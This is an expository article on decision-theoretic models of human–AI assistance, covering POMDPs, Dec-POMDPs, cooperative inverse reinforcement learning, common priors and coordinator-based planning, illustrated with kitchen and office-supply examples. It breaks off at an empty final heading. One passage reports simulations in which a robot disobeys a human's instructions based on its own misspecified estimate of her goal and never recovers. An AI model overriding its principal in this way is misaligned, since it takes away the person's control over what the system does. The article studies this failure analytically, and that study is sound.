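# Joint planning by humans and AI systems that hold different information about their goal

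## What does each party know, and what are they planning for?

In joint planning by humans and AI systems with different information, a person and a machine want the same outcome but know different things. The person may know the goal while the machine has to guess it. The machine may have sensor readings that the person lacks, or the two may expect different results from the same action. Researchers in decision theory and artificial intelligence model these situations mathematically and ask what each party should do, given what it knows and what it can expect of the other. The models of step-by-step decisions come from operations research. Much of the theory of belief comes from economics, where people with different information regularly deal with one another.

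A kitchen example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A person walks in wanting either tea or coffee and does not say which. A robot at the counter can fetch a teabag or grind coffee beans, and its goal is to help make the drink the person wants.

### From one decision-maker to two

Suppose first that the robot works alone and knows the order. The *state* is everything about the kitchen that matters to the task, such as whether the kettle is full and what is in the mug. An *action* is something the robot can do. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for every state and action. For example, flipping the kettle's switch might lead to hot water with probability 0.98 and to a blown fuse with probability 0.02. The *reward* is a number that scores what happens, say one point for the right drink. These four parts make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means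 that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An MDP assumes that the decision-maker can see the state, but a robot in a real kitchen can't see how much milk is in an opaque carton. In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, the robot gets observations that depend on the state without revealing it, such as the carton feeling light. It therefore acts on a *belief*, a probability distribution over whatever it does not know. A POMDP policy maps the history of observations, or the belief that summarizes it, to an action. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought these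 methods from operations research to artificial intelligence.

With the person back in the kitchen, the model needs more than one player. In a *Markov game*, several players act, and the next state depends on what all of them do. If every player receives the same reward, nobody has a reason to cheat, and the only obstacles left are ignorance and poor coordination. When the players also see different things, the model becomes a *decentralized* POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states with an initial distribution b₀, actions for each agent, one transition function, one reward function, and a set of observations for each agent with the probabilities of receiving them. Each agent has to choose its actions using only its own history of actions and observations.

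That last condition makes planning computationally demanding. With two possible observations and five steps, an agent can face 31 observation histories. If it has two actions, it has 2³¹ possible policies, about two billion, and a team of two such agents has roughly 4.6 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs of policies.

A Dec-POMDP has one set of starting probabilities, b₀, and one transition function, which describes how the world changes in response to the agents' actions. Both apply to all the agents, even though they observe different things.

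### Three things to differ about

The person and the robot can differ in what they know about the *goal*. In the models, the goal is a reward parameter θ, here either tea or coffee, that determines the reward. Only the person knows θ. This is the situation in an assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines as a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs.

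They can also differ about the *current state*. She may remember finishing the milk last night, while the robot has a reading from the kettle's thermometer. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by giving the human and the assistant each a partial view of the world.

The human and the robot can also disagree about *how actions change the world*. The human thinks the steam wand will scald the milk with probability 0.6, while the robot's model gives 0.1. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies pairs like this, which have the same reward but may disagree on the transition probabilities.

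The goal is the easiest of these to follow through a calculation. Say the robot starts with a belief of 0.3 for tea and 0.7 for coffee. Tea and coffee both need hot water and a mug, so her first move does not settle the matter, but she has habits. When she wants tea she fills the kettle first nine times out of ten, and otherwise takes down a mug. When she wants coffee she starts with the kettle only three times out of ten. She fills the kettle. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of what happened under that hypothesis, then rescales so that the results add up to one:

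P(tea | kettle) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 0.56

The robot's best guess has changed from coffee to tea, so it should fetch a teabag. If she had taken down a mug, the same calculation would have given tea a probability of about 0.06.

The 0.9 and the 0.3 describe her policy, and the robot needs some source for them. If it assumed that she starts with the kettle equally often for either drink, the two likelihoods would cancel and its belief would stay at 0.3. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, point out that a distinctive feature of assistance games is that the change in the robot's belief depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else.

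### Different information, or different priors

Any of these differences can arise in two quite distinct ways, and most of what follows turns on which one it is.

In the milder case the parties have a *common prior*. They start from the same probabilities and differ later only because they have observed different things. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people both regard every bias as equally likely, and each makes one private toss. The one who saw heads now gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, and the one who saw tails gives it 1/3. Once they tell each other, both know that the coin has come up once each way and move to 1/2.

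Aumann's theorem goes further, because the parties need not exchange their observations. An event is *common knowledge* if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. If two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Reaching that point can take several rounds of announcements. Someone who has seen three heads and one tail also arrives at 2/3, so the other party cannot tell from "2/3" alone how much evidence it is based on. Each party may reasonably give more weight to its own tosses until further announcements bring their probabilities into agreement.

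The assistance-game literature routinely assumes a common prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for example, assume that both players know the distribution from which θ is drawn. As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note, this lets either player compute the robot's belief. The person can therefore work out what the robot currently thinks she wants and plan around it.

The harder case is *different priors*. Suppose the manufacturer set the robot's prior for tea at 0.1, from regional sales figures, while the person takes 0.3 to be the sensible starting point and assumes that the robot starts there too. She fills the kettle. Both witness it, and both have her habits right. By her reckoning the robot is now at 0.56 and about to fetch a teabag. In fact it has gone from 0.1 to 0.25, and it grinds the beans. There is no hidden observation that either could hand over to close the gap. (She could say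 "tea", of course. Few goals are that easy to state.)

More evidence may still help. Each filled kettle multiplies the odds on tea by 0.9/0.3 = 3, whatever they were before. If she wants the same drink every day and fills the kettle first on five mornings in a row, a prior of 0.3 rises to 0.99 and a prior of 0.1 to 0.96, which are close enough for practical purposes. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents the general result, due to Blackwell and Dubins, that people with different priors come to assign similar probabilities to all future events, provided they agree on which events have probability zero and on how the data arise under each hypothesis.

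Both provisos matter. A robot that initially assigns zero probability to tea will still assign it zero however many kettles she fills. Ruling out a possibility in this way can also lead to beliefs that no common prior could have produced. In *Data as Commodity* (2025), a paper on pricing information, for example, players are certain that everybody has only the basic data when some have more.

The agreement about how data arise may be even more fragile. If the manufacturer entered her habits backwards, with 0.3 for tea and 0.9 for coffee, each kettle she filled would push the robot further towards coffee, while she would think she was asking for tea more and more clearly. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2008), in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning*, showed that even a vanishingly small uncertainty about how signals relate to the truth can leave a substantial gap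 between two people's beliefs after infinitely many signals.

The person and the robot can disagree about transition probabilities because they have different information or because they hold different fixed beliefs. Suppose they began with the same uncertain beliefs about the steam wand, and she has since watched it ruin a jug of milk. She then has information that the robot lacks, and sharing it will bring their estimates together. If each instead treats its own estimate as settled, telling the robot about the jug won't change its estimate, because it will count the incident as the one failure in ten it already expects.

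Economists have argued for decades over whether rational people can have different priors. John Harsanyi held that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. By contrast, Leonard Savage's theory allows two reasonable people to hold different degrees of confidence given the same evidence, as *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) recounts. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists had so readily accepted that utilities differ from person to person, but hardly accepted that probabilities do. Aumann conceded that exchanging information reconciles people only if they disagree because their information differs, not because of "innate" differences in their priors.

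The common prior assumption looks even weaker for a person and a machine. Harsanyi's argument concerns two reasoners who have always had the same information. A kitchen robot's prior comes from an engineer's choice or a training set, and its owner has never seen either. Researchers keep the common prior in these models largely because it makes the mathematics work. With one distribution, expected reward is a single number that both parties would compute in the same way.

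### What to ask of a joint policy

A *joint policy*, or policy pair, is one policy for the human and one for the assistant, evaluated together by the reward they share. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses about the simplest version. The human sees the goal θ and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive the reward. Her policy is then a map from goals to actions, and the assistant's is a map from her actions to its own. In the kitchen example, there are two drinks, two first moves and two responses, so each party has four possible policies and there are sixteen pairs.

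An obvious requirement for a pair is that it earn as much shared reward as any pair can. The right drink earns one point, and the common prior that she wants tea is 0.3. In one of the sixteen pairs, she fills the kettle when she wants tea and takes down a mug when she wants coffee, and the robot responds to the kettle with a teabag and to the mug with beans. They get the drink right every time, so the pair's expected reward is 1, the highest possible.

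Each party should also be willing to carry out its part of the plan, given its own information. The usual test is whether each party's policy is a *best response*, meaning the policy that does best against the other party's fixed policy. When the parties have a shared reward and a common prior, an optimal pair of policies always passes this test, because if one party could do better by deviating, the pair would not have been optimal. Emmons and colleagues point out that optimal pairs are Nash equilibria, in which each policy is a best response to the other.

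A pair can pass the test and still do poorly. Suppose the robot always grinds beans and the person always takes down a mug, whatever she wants. Her action carries no information, so the robot's best option is to bet on coffee. The robot ignores her, so she has no reason to act differently. Each is responding as well as possible to the other, but together they earn only 0.7.

Without shared probabilities, the two demands can also diverge in another way. In the steam wand example, suppose well-steamed milk is worth 1 point, cold milk 0.5 and scalded milk 0. Steaming is worth 0.9 by the robot's probabilities, which makes it clearly the better plan, but only 0.4 by hers, so she would rather have the milk cold. If the plan requires her to pass the jug, she may well not pass it. "The pair that earns the most" is undefined here until somebody specifies whose probabilities to use.

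Even if the human and the robot fully agree on the probabilities, they may not follow the same optimal pair. The kitchen has a second pair worth 1, the mirror image of the first, in which the human takes down a mug for tea and fills the kettle for coffee, and the robot interprets her actions accordingly. A planner that compares only totals has no reason to prefer either pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the optimal pair is the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, and they leave choosing among several optimal pairs to later work. The person in the kitchen has coordinated with nobody and follows her habits, nine in ten and three in ten. Given those habits, the robot gets the drink right 76% of the time if it plays its half of the first pair, but only 24% of the time if it plays its half of the second.

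## What should each do when only the human knows the goal?

In the kitchen example, the robot gets the drink right 76% of the time by treating the person's habits as a fixed fact about the room. Some models of assistance treat the human's habits the same way. Others let her choose her habits with the robot in mind, which changes the best plan for both of them.

### The human as part of the environment

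Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, describe assistance as a *hidden-goal MDP*. It has a set of states S, a finite set of goals G, actions A for the person and A′ for the assistant, a transition function T, a reward function R, the person's policy π, and starting distributions I_S over states and I_G over goals. Each episode begins with a randomly drawn state and goal, and then the person and the assistant take turns acting. The assistant sees the state and the person's actions but never the goal, and it can usually choose to do nothing. Its task is to maximize the person's expected total reward.

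The policy π is part of the problem's description, like T. It gives the probability of each of her actions for every state and goal, and it need not be good. She reacts to the state the assistant leaves her in, but she never acts to influence what the assistant learns.

If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP, with the human's next move folded into the transition probabilities. A hidden-goal MDP is therefore a set of ordinary MDPs, one per goal, and the assistant doesn't know which one it is in. In the worst case, this is no easier than a general POMDP, even though only the goal is hidden and it stays fixed for the whole episode. Fern and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. This holds even when the outcome of every action is certain, because the randomness in her policy is enough to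 make the problem hard. The proof uses rather contrived cases, though, in which her actions reveal practically nothing about her goal until it is too late to help.

The problem is easier when the person is more cooperative. Suppose the assistant can prepare one action for her before each of her moves. If the action suits her goal, she takes it and the team earns a bonus of 1. Otherwise she carries on as before, and no harm is done. Fern and colleagues show that an assistant that looks only at the next move does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. Its expected loss relative to that assistant is at most the entropy of the goal distribution.

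When the human's goal fully determines her action, the assistant prepares the action it thinks most likely. Any other action has a probability of at most one half, so by Bayes' rule, seeing her take it at least doubles the probability of her true goal. If she is looking for one of eight equally likely folders, the assistant can therefore guess wrong at most three times.

### The human as a player

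Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took π out of the problem's description and left it for the human to choose. Their assistance game is the tuple

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

where S is the set of world states, Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions of human and robot, T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) gives the probability of the next state, Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, P₀ is the distribution of the starting state and θ together, and γ is the discount factor.

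Play starts with a draw of (s₀, θ) from P₀. The human sees θ and the robot does not, though both know P₀. At each step both see the current state, choose their actions, and see what the other chose. The world then moves on according to T. Both receive the same reward, and the pair of policies should maximize

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

over the possible starting states and goals. The robot's policy takes only the history of states and actions as its input, so it can't work out θ by looking at its own score.

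A hidden-goal MDP is nearly the same thing, with θ standing for a goal state. The important difference is that the human now has a reason to teach. An action that earns less today may be worth taking if it helps the robot to earn more tomorrow. Nobody has to write teaching or learning into the reward, because both follow from maximizing it. (They follow because there is only one reward. When a robot serves several people who want different things, as Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out, each has an incentive to mislead it.)

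The game also differs from *inverse reinforcement learning*, the standard method of inferring a reward function from behavior that is assumed to be close to optimal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), gives the example of a robot that watches someone's morning routine. If it infers her reward function and naively adopts it, it will wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, it would have her coffee ready while she is still washing. That flaw is easy to fix, but he thinks a second is more fundamental. The standard method assumes that she behaves as though nobody were watching, and people who know that a robot is learning from them will often act differently.

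### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show why the human should do something else with a two-move example. The human needs office supplies, and p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q to her. The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over that range. She goes first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

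The robot will learn nothing more, so it should maximize expected reward under the belief it has. Because the reward is linear in θ, its expectation depends only on the mean of that belief, m, and the robot should act as if θ were equal to m. The expected reward is 90(1 − m) for 90 staples, 50 for 50 of each, and 90m for 90 paperclips. The mixed batch is best when m is between 4/9 and 5/9.

Now suppose the human is an expert who ignores the robot and makes whatever is immediately worth most to her. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. She makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. Making one of each is as good as the other options only when θ is exactly 0.5.

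A robot that knows this and sees two staples will conclude that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5. The mean is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. After two paperclips the mean is 0.75 and it makes 90 paperclips. If she makes one of each, θ must be 0.5, and it makes 50 of each. The robot is doing the best it can against an expert. But given that this is how the robot will respond, her choice is now worth far more than the two items she makes:

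| She makes | Worth at once | The robot then makes | Worth later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 2(1 − θ) | 90 staples | 90(1 − θ) | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 2θ | 90 paperclips | 90θ | 92θ |

Making one of each is better than making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92. It is better than making two paperclips when θ < 51/92. So she should make one of each when θ is between roughly 0.446 and 0.554. At θ = 0.49, for example, making one of each instead of two staples lowers the value of her own output by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's output from 45.9 to 50.

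The robot has no reason to change its responses, so each policy is a best response to the other. When the human makes one of each, the robot now infers that θ is in the interval, but the mean of the interval is still 0.5. When the human makes two staples, the robot now infers that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, and making 90 staples is still its best reply.

Expert behavior is a poor way to teach because many goals lead to the same action. A human with θ = 0.01 and one with θ = 0.49 would both make two staples, although they want quite different things from the robot. The second human can show the robot that her goal is different by accepting a slightly worse result from her own move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write this result as br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ, where πᴱ is the expert's policy and br stands for best response. A robot that expects expert demonstrations can therefore give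 the human a reason to stop providing them. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to do this, and that software built on wrong assumptions about its users is notorious for failing.

The average gain in this example is small. Averaged over the uniform prior, the expert and her robot earn a total of 69, while the teaching human and her robot earn about 69.27. Only about one value of θ in nine falls inside the interval. But a robot that knew θ from the start would raise the total only to 69.28, so the human's small change of habit recovers almost all the reward lost because the robot didn't know θ.

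### Teaching on a grid

A game this small can be solved by hand. To study a larger one, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot moving around a two-dimensional grid. The reward of each square is a weighted sum of features, which measure how close the square is to certain fixed points. Both parties know the features, but only the human knows the weights, θ. She steers for the first half of the time while the robot watches. The robot then starts again from a random square and acts alone.

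They compared two ways of steering. The expert collects as much reward as possible during the demonstration. The instructive demonstrator chooses the path τ that maximizes

φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the sum of the features along the path, and φ_θ is the sum the robot would expect from somebody with weights θ. The first term is the reward collected along the path, and the second is a penalty for misleading the robot about θ, with η setting the size of the penalty. In the illustrated example, the expert goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that square is. The instructive path visits both high-reward areas.

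The full experiment used 500 random draws of θ with either 3 or 10 features and tried both demonstrations on each draw. The main measure was *regret*, the reward the robot would collect if it knew θ minus what it collects using its estimate. The instructive demonstrations led to significantly lower regret and to estimates that were closer to the truth on two other measures. The advantage on those two measures was larger with 3 features than with 10, which the researchers took to mean that fewer features are easier to teach.

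Both demonstrators were programs, and the instructive one had an accurate model of how the robot would interpret what it saw. The result therefore measures how much good teaching helps this particular robot, but not whether people would teach it that way.

A follow-up experiment varied λ, the parameter in the robot's learning method that sets how competent it expects the human to be. At zero the robot expects random behavior, and as λ goes to infinity it expects perfection. The instructive demonstrator's regret was lowest at intermediate values of λ. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from watching her, because it considers every path equally likely whatever she wants. If it expects perfection, she can't show it which of the goals that share a best path is hers. A robot that expects a moderately noisy human treats a slightly worse path as slightly less likely, by an amount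 that depends on θ, so she can signal θ through her choice of path.

The machine can also make her behavior more informative. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the machine commits to a policy and announces it at the start of each episode, and the human then responds to it. In one example, she is trying to reach a target in a maze and the machine controls the doors. Her route through a single layout may fit many possible targets, but the machine can change which doors are unlocked from one episode to the next and see how she adapts. In the paper's experiments, this gave it a much better estimate of the reward than watching her in a fixed environment.

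### Learning and acting as one problem

On the grid, the robot finished learning before it began to act. Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that an assistant should not be built that way, and Shah explains why on the podcast TalkRL. One design has two modules. The first estimates what the person wants, as a single guess or a probability distribution, and the second acts on that estimate. The alternative combines both jobs in one decision problem, an *assistance POMDP*. The reward parameter θ becomes a hidden part of the state, and the human's behavior, which depends on θ, becomes part of the transition dynamics.

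This again treats the human as part of the environment, as Fern and colleagues did. Her policy is fixed in advance, so any teaching she does must already be part of it. The advantage is that the robot can plan to learn something later and prepare for it now.

In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three need the same crust, so the robot should make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask about the filling and then finish the pie. The two-module design can't express this plan, because the first module has to finish asking before the second starts baking.

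A robot that plans this way will also ask only questions that are relevant to what it is likely to do. Shah imagines a household robot with a separate learning module that asks its owner when she likes to eat, what color she would paint the house, and where she would prefer to hide if aliens landed. All three questions are about her preferences, θ, but the last one can wait because the robot is unlikely to need the answer soon. The learning module can't take this into account, because only the module that chooses actions has information about what the robot is likely to do.

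Suppose the robot in the kitchen example is considering a single question. Interrupting the person takes 0.1 points off the score, and she always answers truthfully. After she fills the kettle, the robot's best guess is tea, with a probability of 0.56. Asking would raise its chance of success by 0.44, so it should ask. If she takes down a mug instead, the probability of coffee is already 0.94. Asking would add only 0.06, so the robot should grind the beans without asking. If there are no biscuits, asking about her favorite one is useless because the answer wouldn't change what the robot does.

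The third advantage Shah describes is that the robot can help with the task it is learning from. For example, when it sees someone collecting the ingredients for a pie, it can get out the mixing bowl. If learning and acting were separate phases, it would have to watch the person make an entire pie and could only help with the next one. Alternating between a learning module and an acting module, ten steps at a time, doesn't fix this, because neither module accounts for what the other will do.

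Shah says the argument concerns perfect planners. His group wrote down the mathematics and asked whether the optimal behavior was what one would want, leaving aside how to compute it. A perfect planner has to maintain a probability for every reward function the person might have, which is intractable for all but small problems. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, note that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings. Their system uses a neural network to predict θ and the human's next action. It searches ahead using those predictions because the assistant cannot see the reward and cannot know the next state until the human has moved.

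### What if the robot is wrong about her?

Everything above depends on someone supplying the human's policy, or the rule by which she chooses it, and a prior that gives some weight to her true goal. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues warn that inferring goals can fail either because people are not noisily rational in the way the robot assumes or because the list of candidate goals is wrong. They propose that the assistant instead increase the human's *empowerment*, roughly her ability to bring about many different outcomes. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops the same idea, on the grounds that even a slightly wrong reward function can lead an assistant to do real harm.

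In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied people who are still finding out what they like, and found that a robot with the wrong model of the human's policy can do worse than no robot at all. The robot also can't learn the human's policy and goal together just by watching for long enough, because somebody who always takes the best action for a reward R behaves exactly like somebody who always takes the worst action for −R. The LessWrong post *reward learning summary* describes the general result as a no-free-lunch theorem: once the robot knows what the person does in every situation, further watching provides no evidence about which combination of reward and planning method produced it. Shah, who had tried to learn people's biases instead of assuming them, explains on AXRP (2020) that this fails without extra assumptions.

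The robot cannot correct an error in its prior if the prior gives the true goal zero probability, as when a robot has ruled out tea. Suppose the woman with the paperclips has a small cupboard and wants no more than twenty items of any kind. No value of θ represents this preference. Whatever she makes on her turn, the robot will deliver at least 90 items and be confident that it has understood her.

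Hadfield-Menell thinks missing features like this are the main way such systems go wrong. On AXRP, he describes simulations in which a human repeatedly tells a robot which of ten actions to take, and the robot may disobey if another action seems better based on its own estimate of her goal. Irrelevant extra features did little harm, because the robot eventually learned to ignore them. When enough relevant features were missing, the robot could disobey on the first round, and it generally never really recovered.

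Defenders of the approach reply that the robot can be uncertain about her policy as well as her goal. Fern and colleagues already started with a prior that favors near-optimal policies and updated it as the assistant watched. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), the assistant keeps beliefs about both a person's biases and her reward, and reduces its uncertainty where that affects a decision. It only advises her, so she can reject a bad idea. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the assistant uses its belief about the user's cognitive limits to decide whether to suggest an action, offer a reminder or do nothing.

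Using a prior over policies is a good answer to the complaint that the designer must know the human's policy exactly. But the prior is still an assumption about people, and the no-free-lunch result means that some such assumption is always needed. Some assumptions cause more damage than others when they are wrong. Hadfield-Menell contrasts learning from someone who is trying to get what she wants with learning from someone who uses her actions as a code. A code can carry more information, but there is no limit to how bad the outcome can be if the human and the AI system use different codes.

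In the office supplies example, suppose θ = 0.1, so the human strongly prefers staples. If she makes two staples and the robot then makes staples too, they earn 82.8. If they agree beforehand that making paperclips signals a preference for staples, they earn 81.2. But if she uses that code and the robot doesn't know it, the robot makes paperclips and they earn only 9.2.

Hadfield-Menell, an inventor of the model, defends it modestly. He calls assistance games primarily an analytical tool and does not claim that building current systems as solutions to them would by itself prevent an AI catastrophe. For a product with many users, he would fit the robot's prior over goals to data. To study worst cases, he would make the prior as broad as possible. Where designers doubt that they have found the relevant features, he would have the robot defer to the human for a long initial period. He acknowledges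 that the more goals the robot has to consider, the more the human has to tell it before it is useful.

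## How can two decision problems be turned into one?

The office-supplies game was solved one player at a time, by fixing the expert's policy, finding the robot's best response to it, and then finding the human's best response to the robot. Control engineers call this the *person-by-person* approach when they apply it to several controllers that run one system from different measurements. The procedure stops when each policy is a best response to the other, but the resulting pair can still be a bad one, like the robot that always grinds beans and the person who always takes down a mug. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, warn that such a pair can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

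To be certain of finding the best pair, a planner has to choose both policies together, which is much more work.

### The cost of private information

A computer can solve an MDP in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, like the hidden-goal MDPs of Fern and colleagues. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) showed in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that Dec-POMDPs are *NEXP-complete*, even with only two agents.

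NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, roughly 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. One of them is deciding whether any joint policy for a Dec-POMDP earns at least a given reward, so no polynomial-time method can solve every Dec-POMDP. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps. For n = 4, that is 65,536 steps, compared with 16 for exponential time.

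The proof helps show where the difficulty comes from. It starts with the puzzle of deciding whether a certain grid can be filled with given types of tile, under rules about which may sit next to which. The puzzle is very hard because a short description can specify an enormous grid. Bernstein and colleagues turn it into a game for two agents. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its square. They lose a point if their answers could not belong to the same legal tiling, for example if they name clashing tiles for neighboring squares.

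An agent that saw both squares could name two tiles that fit. But neither agent knows which square the other is looking at, so each agent's policy has to work for every square the other might have seen. They can avoid ever losing a point only if both have the same complete tiling in mind beforehand.

### A coordinator who sees only what both see

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, found a way to use the information that the parties share. Their opening example has one shared fact and one private fact for each party, and each fact has two possible values. In the kitchen, this could mean that the person and the robot can both see whether it is morning or evening, but only she knows whether she slept badly and only the robot knows whether any beans are left. Each then chooses between two actions.

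Each party's policy has to cover four situations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 policies for each and 256 pairs. An imaginary *coordinator* can see the time of day but neither of the private facts. The right action for her may depend on how she slept, so the coordinator gives her a rule, such as "take a mug if you slept badly, otherwise fill the kettle". Nayyar and colleagues call such a rule a *prescription*. Each party has four possible prescriptions in the morning, which makes 16 pairs, and there are another 16 pairs in the evening. The coordinator's choice for one time of day has no effect on the results in the other, so it can treat them separately and evaluate 32 pairs instead of 256.

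When the parties act repeatedly, the method has five steps:

1. Divide what the parties know into a shared part and a private part. The shared part contains the past observations and actions that both know about. Each party's private part contains its latest observation and anything else that it alone remembers.
2. Imagine a coordinator who sees only the shared part. At every step it gives each party a prescription, which the party applies to its private information to get an action.
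3. Write down the coordinator's own decision problem. The hidden state is the state of the world together with both parties' private information. The coordinator's action is a pair of prescriptions, and its observation is whatever the parties have newly shared. Since there is one decision-maker and it forgets nothing, this is a POMDP.
4. Prove that the new problem is equivalent to the old one. Every pair of policies corresponds to a strategy for the coordinator with the same expected reward, and the reverse is also true.
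5. Solve the POMDP and translate the result back. Each party's action now depends on its private information and on the coordinator's belief.

With rewards in place of the costs that Nayyar and colleagues use, the equation to solve is

V(b) = max over (δᴴ, δᴿ) of E[r + γV(b′)]

Here b is the coordinator's belief about the hidden state, δᴴ and δᴿ are the prescriptions for the human and the robot, r is the immediate reward, and b′ is the belief after the next piece of shared information. b′ depends on the prescriptions as well as on what happened. If the coordinator told the human to take a mug only after a bad night, and she takes one, it learns that she slept badly. If it had told her to take a mug however she slept, it would have learned nothing from seeing her take one.

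Mahajan and Mannan explain that the coordinator has to choose whole rules rather than actions because a calculation that both parties can rely on may use only what both know. If the coordinator chose a pair of actions, each party would have to ignore its private information, and the plan would lose whatever that information was worth.

No one has to act as the coordinator. Mahajan and Mannan point out that each party can do the coordinator's calculation itself, because it uses only shared information. Zhang, Miehling and Başar (2019), in *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, designed a planner on this principle and tested it on programs that jointly defend a computer network. Each program builds its own copy of a search tree. They all use the same random numbers, so the copies are identical and the programs don't need to send each other messages.

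The saving depends on how much stays private. A party with two actions and k possible private memories has 2ᵏ prescriptions to choose from at every step. Five private yes-or-no observations give 32 possible memories, and therefore about four billion prescriptions.

### When the goal is the only secret

Assistance games suit this method unusually well. Both players see every state and action, so the human's only private information is θ, and it never grows. The robot has no private information, so its prescription is just an action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to prove that any assistance game reduces to a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of world state and goal. A kitchen with 1,000 states and ten possible drinks gives 10,000 hidden states, however long the game lasts. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also include each party's growing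 history. The researchers describe the difference as an exponential decrease in complexity.

The coordinator also knows exactly what the robot knows, so they have the same belief about θ. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot uses only the current state and this belief to choose its actions, while the human uses both of these and θ itself. The robot doesn't need to remember how it came to believe that tea was likely. This result requires the human and the robot to have a common prior, because the coordinator starts with a single belief.

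A two-step version of the kitchen is small enough to solve completely. Suppose the person wants coffee with probability 0.6 and tea with probability 0.4. She takes down either a mug, which carries no penalty, or a teacup, which carries a penalty of 0.1 because the teacups are on the top shelf. The robot sees which one she took and brews a drink. The right drink gives a reward of 1, whatever it is served in.

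The coordinator works backwards. At the second step it has some belief p that she wants coffee. It should have the robot brew the likelier drink, for an expected reward of p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. At the first step it has four prescriptions to compare:

| Her prescription | Belief in coffee afterwards | Chance of the right drink | Average cost of teacups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a mug | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
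| Always a teacup | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mug for coffee, teacup for tea | 1 after a mug, 0 after a teacup | 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Teacup for coffee, mug for tea | 0 after a mug, 1 after a teacup | 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The best plan is to take a mug for coffee and a teacup for tea. The reverse is just as informative, but she would have to reach for the top shelf more often because she wants coffee more often than tea. Even if the penalty for taking a teacup were 0.9, the best plan would have an expected reward of 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64, still slightly more than always taking a mug.

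The person-by-person approach might never find the best plan. If the robot already takes a teacup to mean coffee, she can't do better than go along with it, and they stay at 0.94. The coordinator compares all four prescriptions, so its result doesn't depend on where it starts.

### Ten trillion prescriptions

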